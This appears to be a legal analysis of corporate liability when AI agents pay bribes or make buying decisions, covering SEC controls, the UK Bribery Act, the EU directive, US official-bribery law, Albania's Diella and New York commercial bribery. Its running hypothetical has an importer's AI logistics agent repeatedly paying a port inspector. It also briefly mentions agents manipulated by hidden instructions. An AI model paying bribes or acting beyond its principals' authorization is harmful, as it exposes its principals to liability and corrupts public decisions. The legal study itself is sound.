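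On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the accounting-controls claim. He held that the provision's history and purpose exclude cybersecurity controls. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, say the ruling curtails the SEC's authority to bring accounting-controls charges. A month earlier, the SEC had used a similar theory in a settlement with the communications company R.R. Donnelley, according to Steptoe & Johnson PLLC's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements*. Morrison (2024), in *Cyber*, reports that SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from that settlement.

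In 2025 the SEC dropped what was left of the SolarWinds case, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Its controls cases after SolarWinds are less open to legal challenge. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* reports that the SEC settled with a utility in December 2024 over how the company recorded surplus materials. The Key Tronic case was also about inventory entries.

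The narrow reading does not protect the importer, because its agent sent cash, and controls over who may send cash are among the clearest accounting controls. But it limits which failures the SEC can pursue. A missing check on payment recipients is an accounting failure, while poor testing of the AI model, or weak protection against outsiders who manipulate the agent with hidden instructions, looks more like a software failure. The ruling would matter most if an agent paid in something other than money. For example, if the importer's agent gave the port's system a copy of valuable shipping data in return for the release, the importer could cite SolarWinds to argue that controls over data are not accounting controls.

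### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has used these provisions much less since the change of administration in 2025. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the SEC announced no FCPA settlements in 2025, and reports circulated that year that it had disbanded its FCPA unit. In February 2026 its enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, said it would take a more measured approach to violations that do not involve fraud, including books-and-records violations.

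Enforcement has continued. In January 2026 the food company ADM agreed to pay $40 million for overstating the performance of its nutrition business, in a case that combined accounting and fraud charges (JD Supra, *When Financial Controls Fail* and *Episode 393- When Financial Controls Fail*). The Key Tronic case followed in April. According to Shah and Wu (2026), in *Key Tronic Case Shows SEC Isn't Ignoring Controls Violations*, it was the first action against a public company without fraud charges under the current SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, who has promised to focus on "genuine harm and bad acts" over technical violations. Key Tronic paid no penalty, but two executives paid $20,000 and $15,000.

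Key Tronic's false entries had inflated one quarter's profit by nearly $1 million. With these priorities, the SEC might not pursue even 20 mislabeled payments a year. But the importer cannot rely on that for long, because the SEC has five years to seek a civil penalty and its priorities can change in that time. The Supreme Court has also made it easier for the SEC to recover profits from wrongdoing. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that in *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided in June, the Court unanimously held that the SEC can do so without proving that investors lost money. Investors would struggle to show any loss from a bribe that cost less than half a day's delay.

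### Private companies and the problem of labeling

The accounting duties apply only to issuers. If a privately owned importer ran the same agent with the same limit, the SEC would have no accounting case against it, although the FCPA's bribery provisions do cover private US companies. An issuer is responsible for the books of the subsidiaries it controls. If it holds half the votes or less in a company, it only has to use its influence in good faith to get that company to adopt proper controls.

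Small errors are also hard to punish in practice, even though the rules set no minimum amount. The Justice Department and the SEC are as selective about small payments under these rules as they are in bribery cases. A single wrong label among 20,000 entries looks like a mistake that a prudent official would simply correct.

Critics can also object that this route mislabels what happened. An order against the importer would find inaccurate books and weak controls, and would not mention that a public official had sold a decision. Con-way's customers and competitors might reasonably have wanted the SEC to call its payments bribes. But the label fits version B rather well as long as nobody at the importer knew about the payment, since the company's own fault was letting software spend money without checking where it went. The label would be far too mild for a manager who found out and let the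 payments continue.

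## Failure-to-prevent offenses in the United Kingdom

When British prosecutors cannot show that a company intended a bribe, they can charge it with failing to prevent one. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business or a business advantage for it. Transparency International UK notes that nobody at the company has to authorize the bribe or even know about it. In the port example, where nobody at the importer knew about the bribe, section 7 works far better against the importer if a human broker paid the inspector than if software did.

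### What section 7 requires

Section 7 applies to UK companies and to foreign ones that carry on part of their business in the UK, so the importer's UK branch probably brings it within the offense. The prosecution must prove that:

- a person associated with the importer
- bribed another person
- intending to win or keep business for the importer, or to gain an advantage in the conduct of its business.

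Under section 7, a payment counts as a bribe only if the associated person "is, or would be, guilty" of bribery under section 1 or section 6. Prosecutors do not have to charge that person. The person needs no close connection with the UK, so a foreign broker can qualify. But the jury must be sure that the person had the state of mind that section 1 or section 6 requires. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company's management had it.

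Section 6, which covers bribing foreign officials, is the easier offense to prove at a port because it does not require improper performance. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2025), a guide by the law firm Peters & Peters, explains that the Bribery Act has no exception for small payments that speed up routine work. If the shipment had its certificate and the inspector was merely slow, the FCPA might excuse a small payment, but the Bribery Act would not.

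### Whether the broker is an associated person

Section 8 defines an associated person as one who "performs services for or on behalf of" the company, in any capacity. A court must look at all the circumstances, not just the formal relationship. The section gives employees, agents and subsidiaries as examples, and presumes that an employee qualifies unless the company shows otherwise.

This test is broader than the American law of agency, which requires the company to control the agent. In version A, a customs broker who files papers and deals with the port on the importer's behalf is very likely an associated person. It makes no difference that software hired the broker. Section 7 can therefore apply to version A even though the senior manager rule cannot.

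A fixer who appears only after the port has stopped the shipment is a harder case, because section 8 requires the court to disregard the bribe when deciding whether someone performs services. If the fixer only carried money to the inspector, that may not count as a service. A prosecutor could reply that the service was getting the shipment released and the bribe was just the method. That argument would be stronger if the fixer had also filed a form or arranged a truck.

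The importer might also argue that the fixer sold it a service and did not act on its behalf. The Home Office's guidance on a newer offense of failing to prevent fraud, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), uses this distinction to exclude outside lawyers and accountants. The argument is weaker for a fixer, because someone who approaches an inspector about the importer's shipment is dealing with the port for the importer.

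The broker must also have intended to benefit the importer. Most brokers mainly want their fee, but this one earns it by ending the importer's costly delay. According to the Home Office guidance, an intention to benefit the company need not be the main motive for a fraud, and a court would probably take the same view of bribery. But section 7 does not apply if the broker made up the inspector's share and never offered the inspector anything, because there was no bribe.

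### When software pays the inspector

Version B has no broker. The importer's employees are associated persons, but none of them bribed anyone, and the inspector who took the money was not working for the importer.

A prosecutor would therefore look for an employee, who could be quite junior, who had used the agent to pay a bribe. If a logistics clerk changed the agent's instructions so that it would "look after" inspectors, the clerk would be guilty of bribery and the importer would need a defense under section 7. The senior manager rule would not apply to a clerk.

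The clerk's instructions might be vaguer than that. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) cites behavioral research showing that people feel more distant from a dishonest act when they delegate it to AI, especially if they ask only for an outcome. But the prosecution would still have to prove that the clerk wanted a bribe, as it would under the innocent-instrument rule.

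Renting the agent from a software company would not make the importer liable for failing to prevent bribery. The supplier is a legal person, and if it ran the agent for the importer, it might count as performing services on the importer's behalf. But the supplier would also have to be guilty of bribery, and nobody there knew about the inspector either.

### Could the agent itself be an associated "person"?

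A prosecutor could argue that section 8 depends on what somebody does for the company, and that the logistics agent does a clerk's work when it books carriers, negotiates with ports and pays bills. Parliament wanted companies to supervise those who act for them, and the importer can control its own software much more closely than it can control a broker abroad. The prosecutor could add that software that behaves like a guilty clerk "would be" guilty if it were human.

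SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that consumer law guidance issued in March 2026 by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, already applies the same rules whether a business uses human or AI agents. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses* quotes the CMA as saying that it doesn't matter whether customers deal with "a person or an AI agent".

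But consumer law puts the duty directly on the business, so a court never has to decide the software's legal status. Section 7 makes a company liable for a crime that someone else committed. The Interpretation Act 1978, which defines common words in British statutes, extends "person" to companies and other bodies of persons but does not mention machines. Section 8 is broad about which persons are associated with a company, but it still requires a person, and lawyers read it that way. Financier Worldwide's *Managing corporate criminal liability risks* (2022) describes an associated person as "human or corporate", and Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* calls the comparison between AI and a legal agent a "false analogy".

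The words "would be" give the prosecutor little help either. They cover a briber whom nobody has prosecuted. Parliament specified which missing element of the bribery offense courts should ignore, the briber's close connection with the UK, and did not include the briber's state of mind.

Even if a judge accepted that the agent was a person, the jury would still have to be sure that it intended to influence the inspector. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes Gabriel Hallevy's argument that an AI program could be directly guilty of a crime. The clearest cases are strict-liability offenses, such as speeding by a self-driving car. Section 7 imposes strict liability on the company, but it depends on bribery offenses that are not themselves strict.

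Criminal courts are also reluctant to extend an offense to conduct its wording does not clearly cover, because people should know in advance what is criminal. A judge would have good reason to leave this change to Parliament. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thinks that giving AI systems legal personality would also require some way to punish them. That is less of an obstacle here, since a section 7 conviction punishes the company, but it shows that treating software as a person would have far-reaching consequences.

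The importer would therefore probably be acquitted in version B, no matter how poor its controls were. The jury considers a company's procedures only after the prosecution has proved a bribe by an associated person. If a clerk had paid the inspector, the importer would have had to justify its controls. A new offense for companies that fail to prevent harm by their AI systems could remove this difference.

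### The adequate-procedures defense

In version A, the importer can still avoid conviction by showing that it more likely than not had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent associated persons from bribing. The Act does not define "adequate", but the Ministry of Justice's guidance gives six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from top management, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review.

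Skansen Interior Limited, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff, was the first company to contest a section 7 charge. Its managing director paid about £10,000 to a project manager at a property company to win contracts worth £6 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction* (2018). The money went through another company that had done no work for Skansen, and Skansen's management board approved the invoices, according to Freeths' *Inadequacy of adequate procedures under Bribery Act*. A new chief executive became suspicious when asked to pay a further £29,000. Skansen withheld the payment, investigated, and reported the matter to the police.

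At trial, Skansen argued that a small company in one open-plan office did not need elaborate rules. It had general ethics policies, checks on invoices and contract clauses that banned bribery. CMS's *The jury is out on compliance* adds that Skansen cited the stopped payment, the largest of the three, as proof that its controls worked. The jury convicted Skansen in February 2018.

Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) reports that Skansen had no separate anti-bribery policy at the time, no proper training and nobody responsible for compliance. Prosecutors presented the more detailed policy it adopted later as an admission that the earlier arrangements were deficient. The court could not impose a penalty because the company was dormant and had no assets. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* points out that a jury trial produces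 no judgment on what counts as adequate procedures, so companies can treat the case as a warning but not as a standard for their own procedures.

The case is worrying for the importer, though, because its agent paid after receiving a message that part of the fee was for the inspector. Skansen's board approved invoices from a company that had done no work, but those invoices did not mention a bribe.

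Most section 7 cases never reach a jury. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend a charge while the company pays and meets other conditions. Financier Worldwide counted 12 such agreements with the Serious Fraud Office by early 2022. Nine included a section 7 charge, and those companies faced penalties and other orders totalling more than £1.4 billion.

One of them, in 2016, involved Sarclad, a supplier to the steel industry that the court at first called XYZ. It agreed to pay about £6.6 million, with substantial help from its overseas parent. In 2019 a jury acquitted the three men charged over the alleged bribery. The outcomes could differ because the agreement relied on facts the company had accepted, while the trial tested the evidence against individuals. WilmerHale notes this difference between negotiated and contested cases. In version B, an importer might settle to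 avoid publicity even though it would probably win at trial. But a judge must approve any agreement, and could ask which person was supposed to have paid the bribe.

### Adequate procedures for software that pays

The Ministry of Justice wrote its six principles for companies that supervise people. The table lists possible ways for the importer to apply them to its logistics agent.

| Principle | Possible measure |
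|---|---|
| Proportionate procedures | Stricter checks on port charges than on fuel invoices |
| Top-level commitment | A named senior manager who answers for the agent and accepts delays when it refuses to pay |
| Risk assessment | Tests with missing certificates and demands for bribes, repeated whenever the model changes |
| Due diligence | Payments only to brokers whom an employee has vetted |
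| Communication and training | Anti-bribery terms for brokers, and training for the employees who review payments |
| Monitoring and review | A hold on any payment linked to a message that mentions an official |

Several of these measures match advice that lawyers and regulators already give. WilmerHale recommends assigning a senior manager to high-risk uses of AI, testing against realistic failures, and keeping records of prompts and approvals. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) describes a paper from a forum of UK regulators that calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must defer to a person, and for genuine review by that person.

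The importer could also replace the agent's standing $5,000 limit with narrower permissions. Freshfields describes digital tokens, limited in time and scope, that would let an agent prove a user has authenticated a payment. A similar token could allow one payment to one vetted broker for one shipment. This would stop the agent from hiring a stranger who offered to free the cargo, but not from paying a vetted broker who had decided to bribe someone.

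An instruction such as "never pay officials" would not be enough. Financier Worldwide says that telling associated persons not to pay bribes will rarely, if ever, establish the defense without effective oversight. In version A, the instruction would also miss the main danger, because the agent pays a broker, not an official. The statutory defense depends on procedures to prevent *persons* from bribing, so the importer would have to show what it did to control its brokers as well as its software.

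The test results would probably do the most damage to the importer's defense. Testing the agent was good practice, but the importer changed nothing afterward. The Home Office advises companies that decide not to address a fraud risk to record the decision and the name of the person who authorized it. If the importer had followed similar advice for bribery, it would have had to explain in writing why about 20 improper payments a year were acceptable.

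Adequate procedures do not have to be perfect. The defense matters only when somebody has paid a bribe, so it would be useless if a single bribe proved the procedures inadequate. If the importer's new checks stopped 19 of the 20 improper payments, the importer would have a reasonable case for the defense over the remaining one, particularly if a broker had concealed the inspector's share.

### Failure to prevent fraud

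Since 1 September 2025, a similar offense has covered fraud by associated persons. It applies only to large organizations, which meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Employees, agents and subsidiaries are automatically associated persons when they act in that role. The organization has a defense if its procedures were reasonable or if it was reasonable to have none. Section 7 does not offer the second defense. The fraud must have a link to the UK, such as an act or a loss there.

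This offense has the same gap, because the prosecution must prove that an associated person committed the underlying fraud. One of the listed frauds is false accounting, which requires dishonesty. If a dishonest clerk had entered the port payment as a "logistics fee", the importer might have had to defend its procedures, but nobody has been dishonest if software made the entry and no human knew it was false.

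The wrongdoer in WilmerHale's own example is a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement of a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed the contract and expecting to blame the software if anyone complains. The director's dishonesty exposes the company to liability. If the system had published the announcement without anyone reading it, a prosecutor would have no human wrongdoer to identify.

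Fraud can be easier to prove than bribery even when a human approves the AI's work. A person can commit fraud by false representation if they know a statement *might* be untrue, provided they are also dishonest and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. A manager who knows that an AI system often invents facts, and approves its statements unchecked, may therefore come close to having the required knowledge. Section 1 of the Bribery Act has no equivalent rule for a payment that might be a bribe.

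The Fraud Act 2006 also addresses machines expressly. A person can commit fraud under it by submitting a false statement to a machine, even if no human receives the statement. The Act has no equivalent rule for a false statement that a machine produces without a dishonest human behind it.

### Lack of supervision under EU law

*Directive (EU) 2026/1021 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) comes closer to describing what the importer did wrong. It requires member states to make companies liable when a lack of supervision or control by someone in a leading position made a corruption offense possible. The directive is in force, but member states have until 1 June 2028 to put most of it into national law. It does not bind Denmark.

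Releasing the agent after the failed tests, and reading its messages only once a quarter, looks like poor supervision. But the offense must be committed for the company's benefit "by a person under its authority", and the directive covers only intentional bribery. It allows courts to infer intention from objective circumstances, which helps prove what a human intended but does not make software a person. Version B would probably fall outside this rule too.

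Version A may be harder to prosecute under the EU directive than under section 7, because an independent broker can perform services for the importer without being under its managers' authority. Skadden's *The EU Anti-Corruption Directive* (2026) describes the directive's approach to corporate liability as "arguably narrower in scope" than the UK offense.

Good compliance can reduce the penalty, and the directive allows countries to treat it as a full defense. The International Bar Association's *The EU’s Anti-Corruption Directive* calls corporate penalties the directive's most striking feature. For bribery by a person in a leading position, the maximum corporate fine must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Fines for failures of supervision need only be proportionate.

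The directive sets minimum rules, so a member state could go further in its national law. It could make a company liable when poor supervision lets its software pay an official, even if no person intended a bribe.

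## Bribery when a government decision is automated

In version C of the port example, an AI system decides which shipments to release, and the importer's agent credits $4,800 to that system's operating budget. Unlike version B, this version has no inspector, and US bribery law requires that the money be given or offered to an *official*.

Section 201, the main federal bribery statute, covers only US federal officials. To test it, suppose that the port is American, that a federal agency runs the release system, and that a human manager at the importer sends the money on purpose. Without the last assumption, the missing state of mind on the paying side would decide every question.

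### Who is an official, and what is an official act

Section 201, reprinted in OpenJurist's *18 USC 201*, defines a public official to include members of Congress, jurors, federal officers and employees, and any "person acting for or on behalf of the United States" in an official function under an agency's authority. That last category can include a private contractor but not software, because software is not a person.

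The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of an official act in a case about Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia. According to Justia's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), he and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from the head of a nutritional supplement company, who wanted public universities to study the company's supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings, hosted events and contacted other officials. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and extortion, but both sides agreed to use section 201's definition of an official act.

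The unanimous holding, set out in SCOTUSblog's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), gives courts two steps:

1. Identify a question or matter that is pending before a public official, or that the law allows someone to bring before one. It must involve a formal exercise of governmental power, comparable to a lawsuit or an agency's ruling, and be specific and focused. Whether a state university would study the supplement qualified. "Virginia business and economic development" was too broad.
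2. Find a decision or action *on* that matter, or an agreement to take one. Pressing another official to act can count, and so can advice that the adviser intends as the basis for another official's act. Setting up a meeting does not count without more.

The Court vacated the convictions because the jury instructions might have let jurors convict McDonnell for the meetings alone.

### Whether an automated output is an official act

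The release of one shipment without its certificate easily satisfies the first step of *McDonnell*. The second step is harder to satisfy because no human considers the shipment.

A prosecutor could argue that the decision belongs to whichever official the law puts in charge of releases. Some statutes already settle this. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a minister's benefit decisions to be made "by a computer" for whose operation an officer is responsible. Without such a statute, courts may hesitate to treat a computer's output as an official's decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on a tax debt. Two of the three appeal judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge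 thought the law should adapt to automated decisions.

*Pintarich* concerned a taxpayer's rights rather than bribery, and an American court need not follow it. A court could sensibly treat the port's release of the shipment as the agency's official act, because it has the same legal effect as a release signed by an inspector. But the offense in version C would still be incomplete, because the official treated as having made the decision would have received nothing and might not know that anyone had paid.

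### Paying the person who configures or overrides the system

Existing law works well when the money goes to a federal employee with power over the system. An employee who overrides a hold in return for $4,800 has made an official decision on a specific shipment.

Paying someone to change the system's settings can also be bribery. The engineer who maintains the system may have no authority to release cargo, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Particular Elements*, part of a manual for prosecutors, says that a bribed official does not need the power to make the final decision. It adds that an established practice in a department can make something an official action even if no statute or regulation mentions it. An engineer who routinely adjusts how heavily the system weighs a missing certificate may therefore be performing official acts, even if the agency's rules don't mention them.

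The defense would have its best argument if the engineer had changed a setting for every importer, because it could call the change general maintenance, too far removed from any particular shipment. *McDonnell* leaves some room for that argument, although a rule about missing certificates is much more focused than economic development. Prosecutors could also use a separate part of Section 201, which prohibits paying an official to act, or fail to act, "in violation of the lawful duty" of the position and does not mention an official act. That part would cover an engineer who took money to ignore a fault that released the importer's cargo.

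### Paying the vendor

Governments often buy such systems from private companies. Whether a vendor's employee is a public official depends on *Dixson v. United States* (1984). The city of Peoria, Illinois, had given a private nonprofit the job of spending federal housing grants. Two of the nonprofit's executives took $42,604 in kickbacks from building contractors and argued that they could not be federal officials because they worked for neither the federal government nor a company under contract to it.

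The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It asked whether each executive occupied "a position of public trust with official federal responsibilities". These two did because they decided who got federal money, under federal guidelines. Just working for an organization that receives federal money is not enough. In *United States v. Thomas* (2001), an appeals court applied the same reasoning to a guard at a privately run immigration detention center.

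Under *Dixson*, a company that only rents servers to the port is not a public official. A company that runs the release system daily, sets its thresholds and handles the exceptions probably is, and so are the employees who do that work. A developer that trains the model and hands it over is harder to classify. If the agency tests the model and chooses the release rules, the developer looks like an ordinary supplier. If the agency accepts whatever the developer delivers, the developer has in practice decided how the government will treat each shipment, and a prosecutor can argue that it carries out the federal program.

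A vendor's employee who falls outside *Dixson* may still commit commercial bribery by taking a bribe to betray the employer. For state and local systems, prosecutors can use another federal statute, section 666 of title 18, which covers agents of governments and organizations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal benefits. It defines an agent as "a person authorized to act on behalf of" the organization or government, which could include a vendor but again excludes software. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS continues to curtail prosecutors*, the official business or transaction must be worth at least $5,000. That threshold applies to the business, not the bribe, so a $4,800 payment to release a more valuable cargo could qualify.

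### Rewards paid afterward

The importer might wait until the shipment is released and then reward whoever helped. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 666 prohibits bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards for a past act that the official had not agreed to take in return for payment. The city of Portage, Indiana, had bought trash trucks from a local dealership while James Snyder was mayor, and the dealership later paid him $13,000. Snyder said the money was for consulting, according to Dykema's *Decision Alert*.

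For federal officials, section 201 still makes such a reward a crime, though a lesser one. A thank-you payment to the engineer behind an automated decision is therefore a federal crime if the engineer works for a federal agency. Section 666 does not cover the same payment to an engineer who works for a city, though state law may prohibit it.

The date of the agreement matters more than the date of the payment, so a payment promised before the decision is a bribe even if the money arrives later. This could become important when software deals with the same office hundreds of times. If an importer's agent paid a city engineer after each of ten favorable releases, the first payment might be a gratuity, but jurors could infer from the later ones that the engineer and some human at the importer had come to expect the exchange. If no human there knew of the payments, the engineer might still be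 guilty of agreeing to sell decisions, while the question of the importer's guilt would raise the problems of version B.

### Giving value to the system itself

Version C removes the engineer and the vendor. Software might plausibly respond to a payment. In Baltaji and Varshney's games, leaders running on one model were more lenient toward free riders who offered them points. A port system that has to stay within a computing budget might release cargo in return for a credit.

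In that case, the money has gone to the agency's account, and no official has received or heard of an offer. The manager who sent it may have acted as corruptly as any briber, but a corrupt purpose does not make the system a public official under section 201.

The result changes if a human at the agency learns what is happening. Section 201 applies to an official who corruptly accepts something "personally or for any other person or entity", so a port director can violate it without keeping the money. A director who discovers that the system releases cargo for credits, and promises importers not to change it as long as they fund the agency's budget, is selling official decisions. An importer that accepts the offer is dealing with a human official who can be bribed.

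Version C can still be considered corruption, even though the public received the $4,800 and governments openly sell faster service in many settings. No law authorized this fee, and the importer bought both faster service and an exemption from a certificate that its competitors still had to obtain. Calling the payment a fee would give the port's software the power to sell exemptions that no legislature had authorized.

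### Officials of other countries

The port in the original example is foreign, so section 201 does not apply. The FCPA defines a foreign official as an officer or employee of a foreign government or its agencies and instrumentalities, or of a public international organization, or a person acting for one in an official capacity. An inspector, an engineer at the port authority and many vendors' employees would fit this definition. According to the enforcement agencies' joint guide, the FCPA prohibits payments to foreign officials, not to foreign governments. A credit to a port's operating budget is normally a payment to the government, unless an official uses the budget as a personal account.

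Unlike the FCPA, which punishes those who pay bribes, the 2023 Foreign Extortion Prevention Act punishes foreign officials who corruptly demand or accept them from US companies and certain others. It could apply to the inspector in version B, who deals with a US-listed importer. In version C, it applies to no one unless an official used the system to collect the money.

The United Nations Convention against Corruption, the main global treaty on the subject, defines a public official broadly, including anyone who performs a public function or provides a public service, as national law defines those terms, whether or not the state pays them. That would help prosecutors in a country that left port decisions to a vendor. The treaty also covers an advantage meant for another "person or entity", such as a port authority. But each part of its definition of an official refers to a person, and the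 bribe must be intended to make that person act or refrain from acting.

English law may come closer to covering version C. Section 1 of the Bribery Act prohibits giving an advantage to "another person" to induce "a person" to perform a function improperly, and the two need not be the same. If the port authority is a legal body, it counts as a person, so a prosecutor could argue that the manager paid it to release the cargo improperly. No court appears to have decided such a case. The defense would reply that the authority's board expected its system to follow the rules and never agreed to anything. Section 1 weakens that reply because it concerns what the giver intended and does not require the recipient to agree.

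### Other charges against the payer

If no official received the money, American prosecutors would look for a charge that does not require an official recipient. The table lists what the main possible charges require.

| Charge | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|
| Honest-services fraud | A scheme, with intent to defraud, in which someone who owes a duty of loyal service takes a bribe or kickback; use of mail or electronic communications |
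| Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property through a material deception; intent to defraud; use of electronic communications |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement between at least two people to obstruct a federal function by dishonest means; a step toward carrying it out |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Depending on the charge, intentional access without permission that obtains information, or knowingly sending data or commands to cause damage intentionally |

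Honest-services fraud fails for the same reason as bribery, since nobody took payment to betray a duty. Ordinary wire fraud faces a different obstacle because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued video poker licenses were not its property, and permission to move a shipment looks similar. If the system had also waived unpaid customs duties because of a false statement, the charge would be much stronger, because the lost revenue would be property.

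Conspiracy to defraud the United States is the most promising of the four charges. Under *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), it covers obstructing the government's lawful functions by deceit or other dishonest means, even if the government loses no property. Two managers who agreed to pay the release system and disguise the credit as a routine port charge could be guilty, but a manager acting alone with an AI agent could not. The charge also protects only the US government, so it would not apply at a foreign port.

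A computer misuse charge would be difficult because the port lets importers send payments to its system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into the database and his reason for using it did not matter. An importer could make the same argument about an open payment portal. The charge would fit better if someone hid instructions in a shipping document to make the system malfunction.

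The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives prosecutors a slightly stronger basis for a charge. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded a former employer's server with emails. The High Court held that an owner's implied consent to receive emails did not extend to those sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a port likewise consents to receive fees but not payments meant to distort its decisions. The defendant must still know that the act is unauthorized. If the importer's software acted alone, as in the original version C, nobody had that knowledge, and no human would be guilty of the four American charges either.

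### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania is the best-known case of a government promising AI a role in public spending. Albania's AI system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

Diella's legal status is much more modest. The president's decree naming 16 ministers left Diella out, and an earlier decree had made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning", as quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

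Little had changed by late 2026. In September the economy minister set autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, the government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November Rama announced that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to start. Diella is to supervise the drafting of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, but the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* states that people will still make the decisions. A corrupt bidder therefore still has to bribe a person, so ordinary bribery law applies.

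The corruption case around Diella also concerns people. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors obtained measures against eight suspects, including the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports seizure orders for more than €40 million in assets, but says that none of the accused had been indicted by mid-August 2026 and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Later that month, police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security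 Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* points out that a story about Diella being arrested for corruption came from a Croatian satirical outlet. The real allegations resemble the case of the bribed engineer more than they resemble version C. If Diella starts evaluating bids, a company could try to pay someone at AKSHI to change the scoring, and that person would be a public official whether or not the software is called a minister.

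## Commercial bribery when an AI agent makes the buying decision

Commercial bribery is secretly paying an employee or other representative to betray the person they work for, whom the law calls the principal. No public official has to be involved. The usual example is a purchasing manager who takes money from a supplier. Companies can now give part of that manager's job to software. In *The Secret Agent*, Newcomb and Webb note that AI agents can research, compare and recommend products, and they suggest that businesses consider forming early alliances with these agents. If such an alliance includes a secret payment, liability depends largely on who receives it.

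The importer's software paid other people in the port example, but here the importer is the possible victim. Suppose its logistics agent also chooses the trucking company that collects 1,000 containers a year. One company charges $1,050 per container, and an equally good rival charges $1,000. A sales manager at the more expensive company is willing to pay to get the work. A prosecutor can look for the manager's intent in the usual way, because the manager is human. The problem is on the receiving side, where software makes the choice.

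### What New York law requires

Section 180.00 of New York's Penal Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Commercial bribing in the second degree*, applies to anyone who:

- gives, offers or agrees to give any benefit
- to an employee, agent or fiduciary (someone with a legal duty of loyalty, such as a trustee)
- without the consent of that person's employer or principal
- intending to influence that person's conduct in the employer's or principal's affairs.

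The offense doesn't require the employee to accept or the employer to lose money. It is a misdemeanor with a maximum of 364 days in jail. According to FindLaw's *Commercial bribing in the first degree*, it becomes a felony if the benefit is worth more than $1,000 and costs the employer more than $250. If the sales manager paid the importer's human logistics manager $2,000 for the contract, the extra $50 per container would bring the importer's loss above $250 with the sixth container.

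A prosecutor could argue that the importer's software is also an "agent", since it deals with truckers on the importer's behalf and section 180.00 does not say that an agent must be a person. The matching offense for recipients, set out in FindLaw's *Commercial bribe receiving in the second degree*, makes this reading difficult. Under that offense, an "employee, agent or fiduciary" commits a crime by taking a benefit "from another person" on the understanding that it will influence their conduct. The word "another" implies that the recipient is a person too. Both sections use the same three nouns, so a court would probably give those nouns the same meaning in each.

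Contract law and agency law do not help the prosecutor either. Gervais and Nay describe AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to the humans or companies behind them. Newcomb and Webb give the example of Air Canada, which had to pay damages after its chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal held that a chatbot is not a separate legal entity. If the software's acts are the importer's own, a benefit given to the software is a benefit given to the importer, and paying a company does not count as bribing its representative.

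The sales manager's beliefs could still matter. Suppose the software signs its emails "Sam, Logistics", and the sales manager offers Sam $2,000, believing Sam is a person. Under New York law, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts made the crime impossible, so this could be attempted commercial bribing. A competitor who made the same offer knowing that Sam was software would probably commit no bribery offense.

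### How a state offense becomes a federal one

Congress has never passed a general law against commercial bribery. Federal prosecutors instead use the Travel Act of 1961, which makes it a crime to cross state lines, or use an interstate facility such as the phone network or the internet, to promote certain other crimes. One of these is "bribery" under state law. The maximum sentence is five years, even if the state treats the bribe as a misdemeanor.

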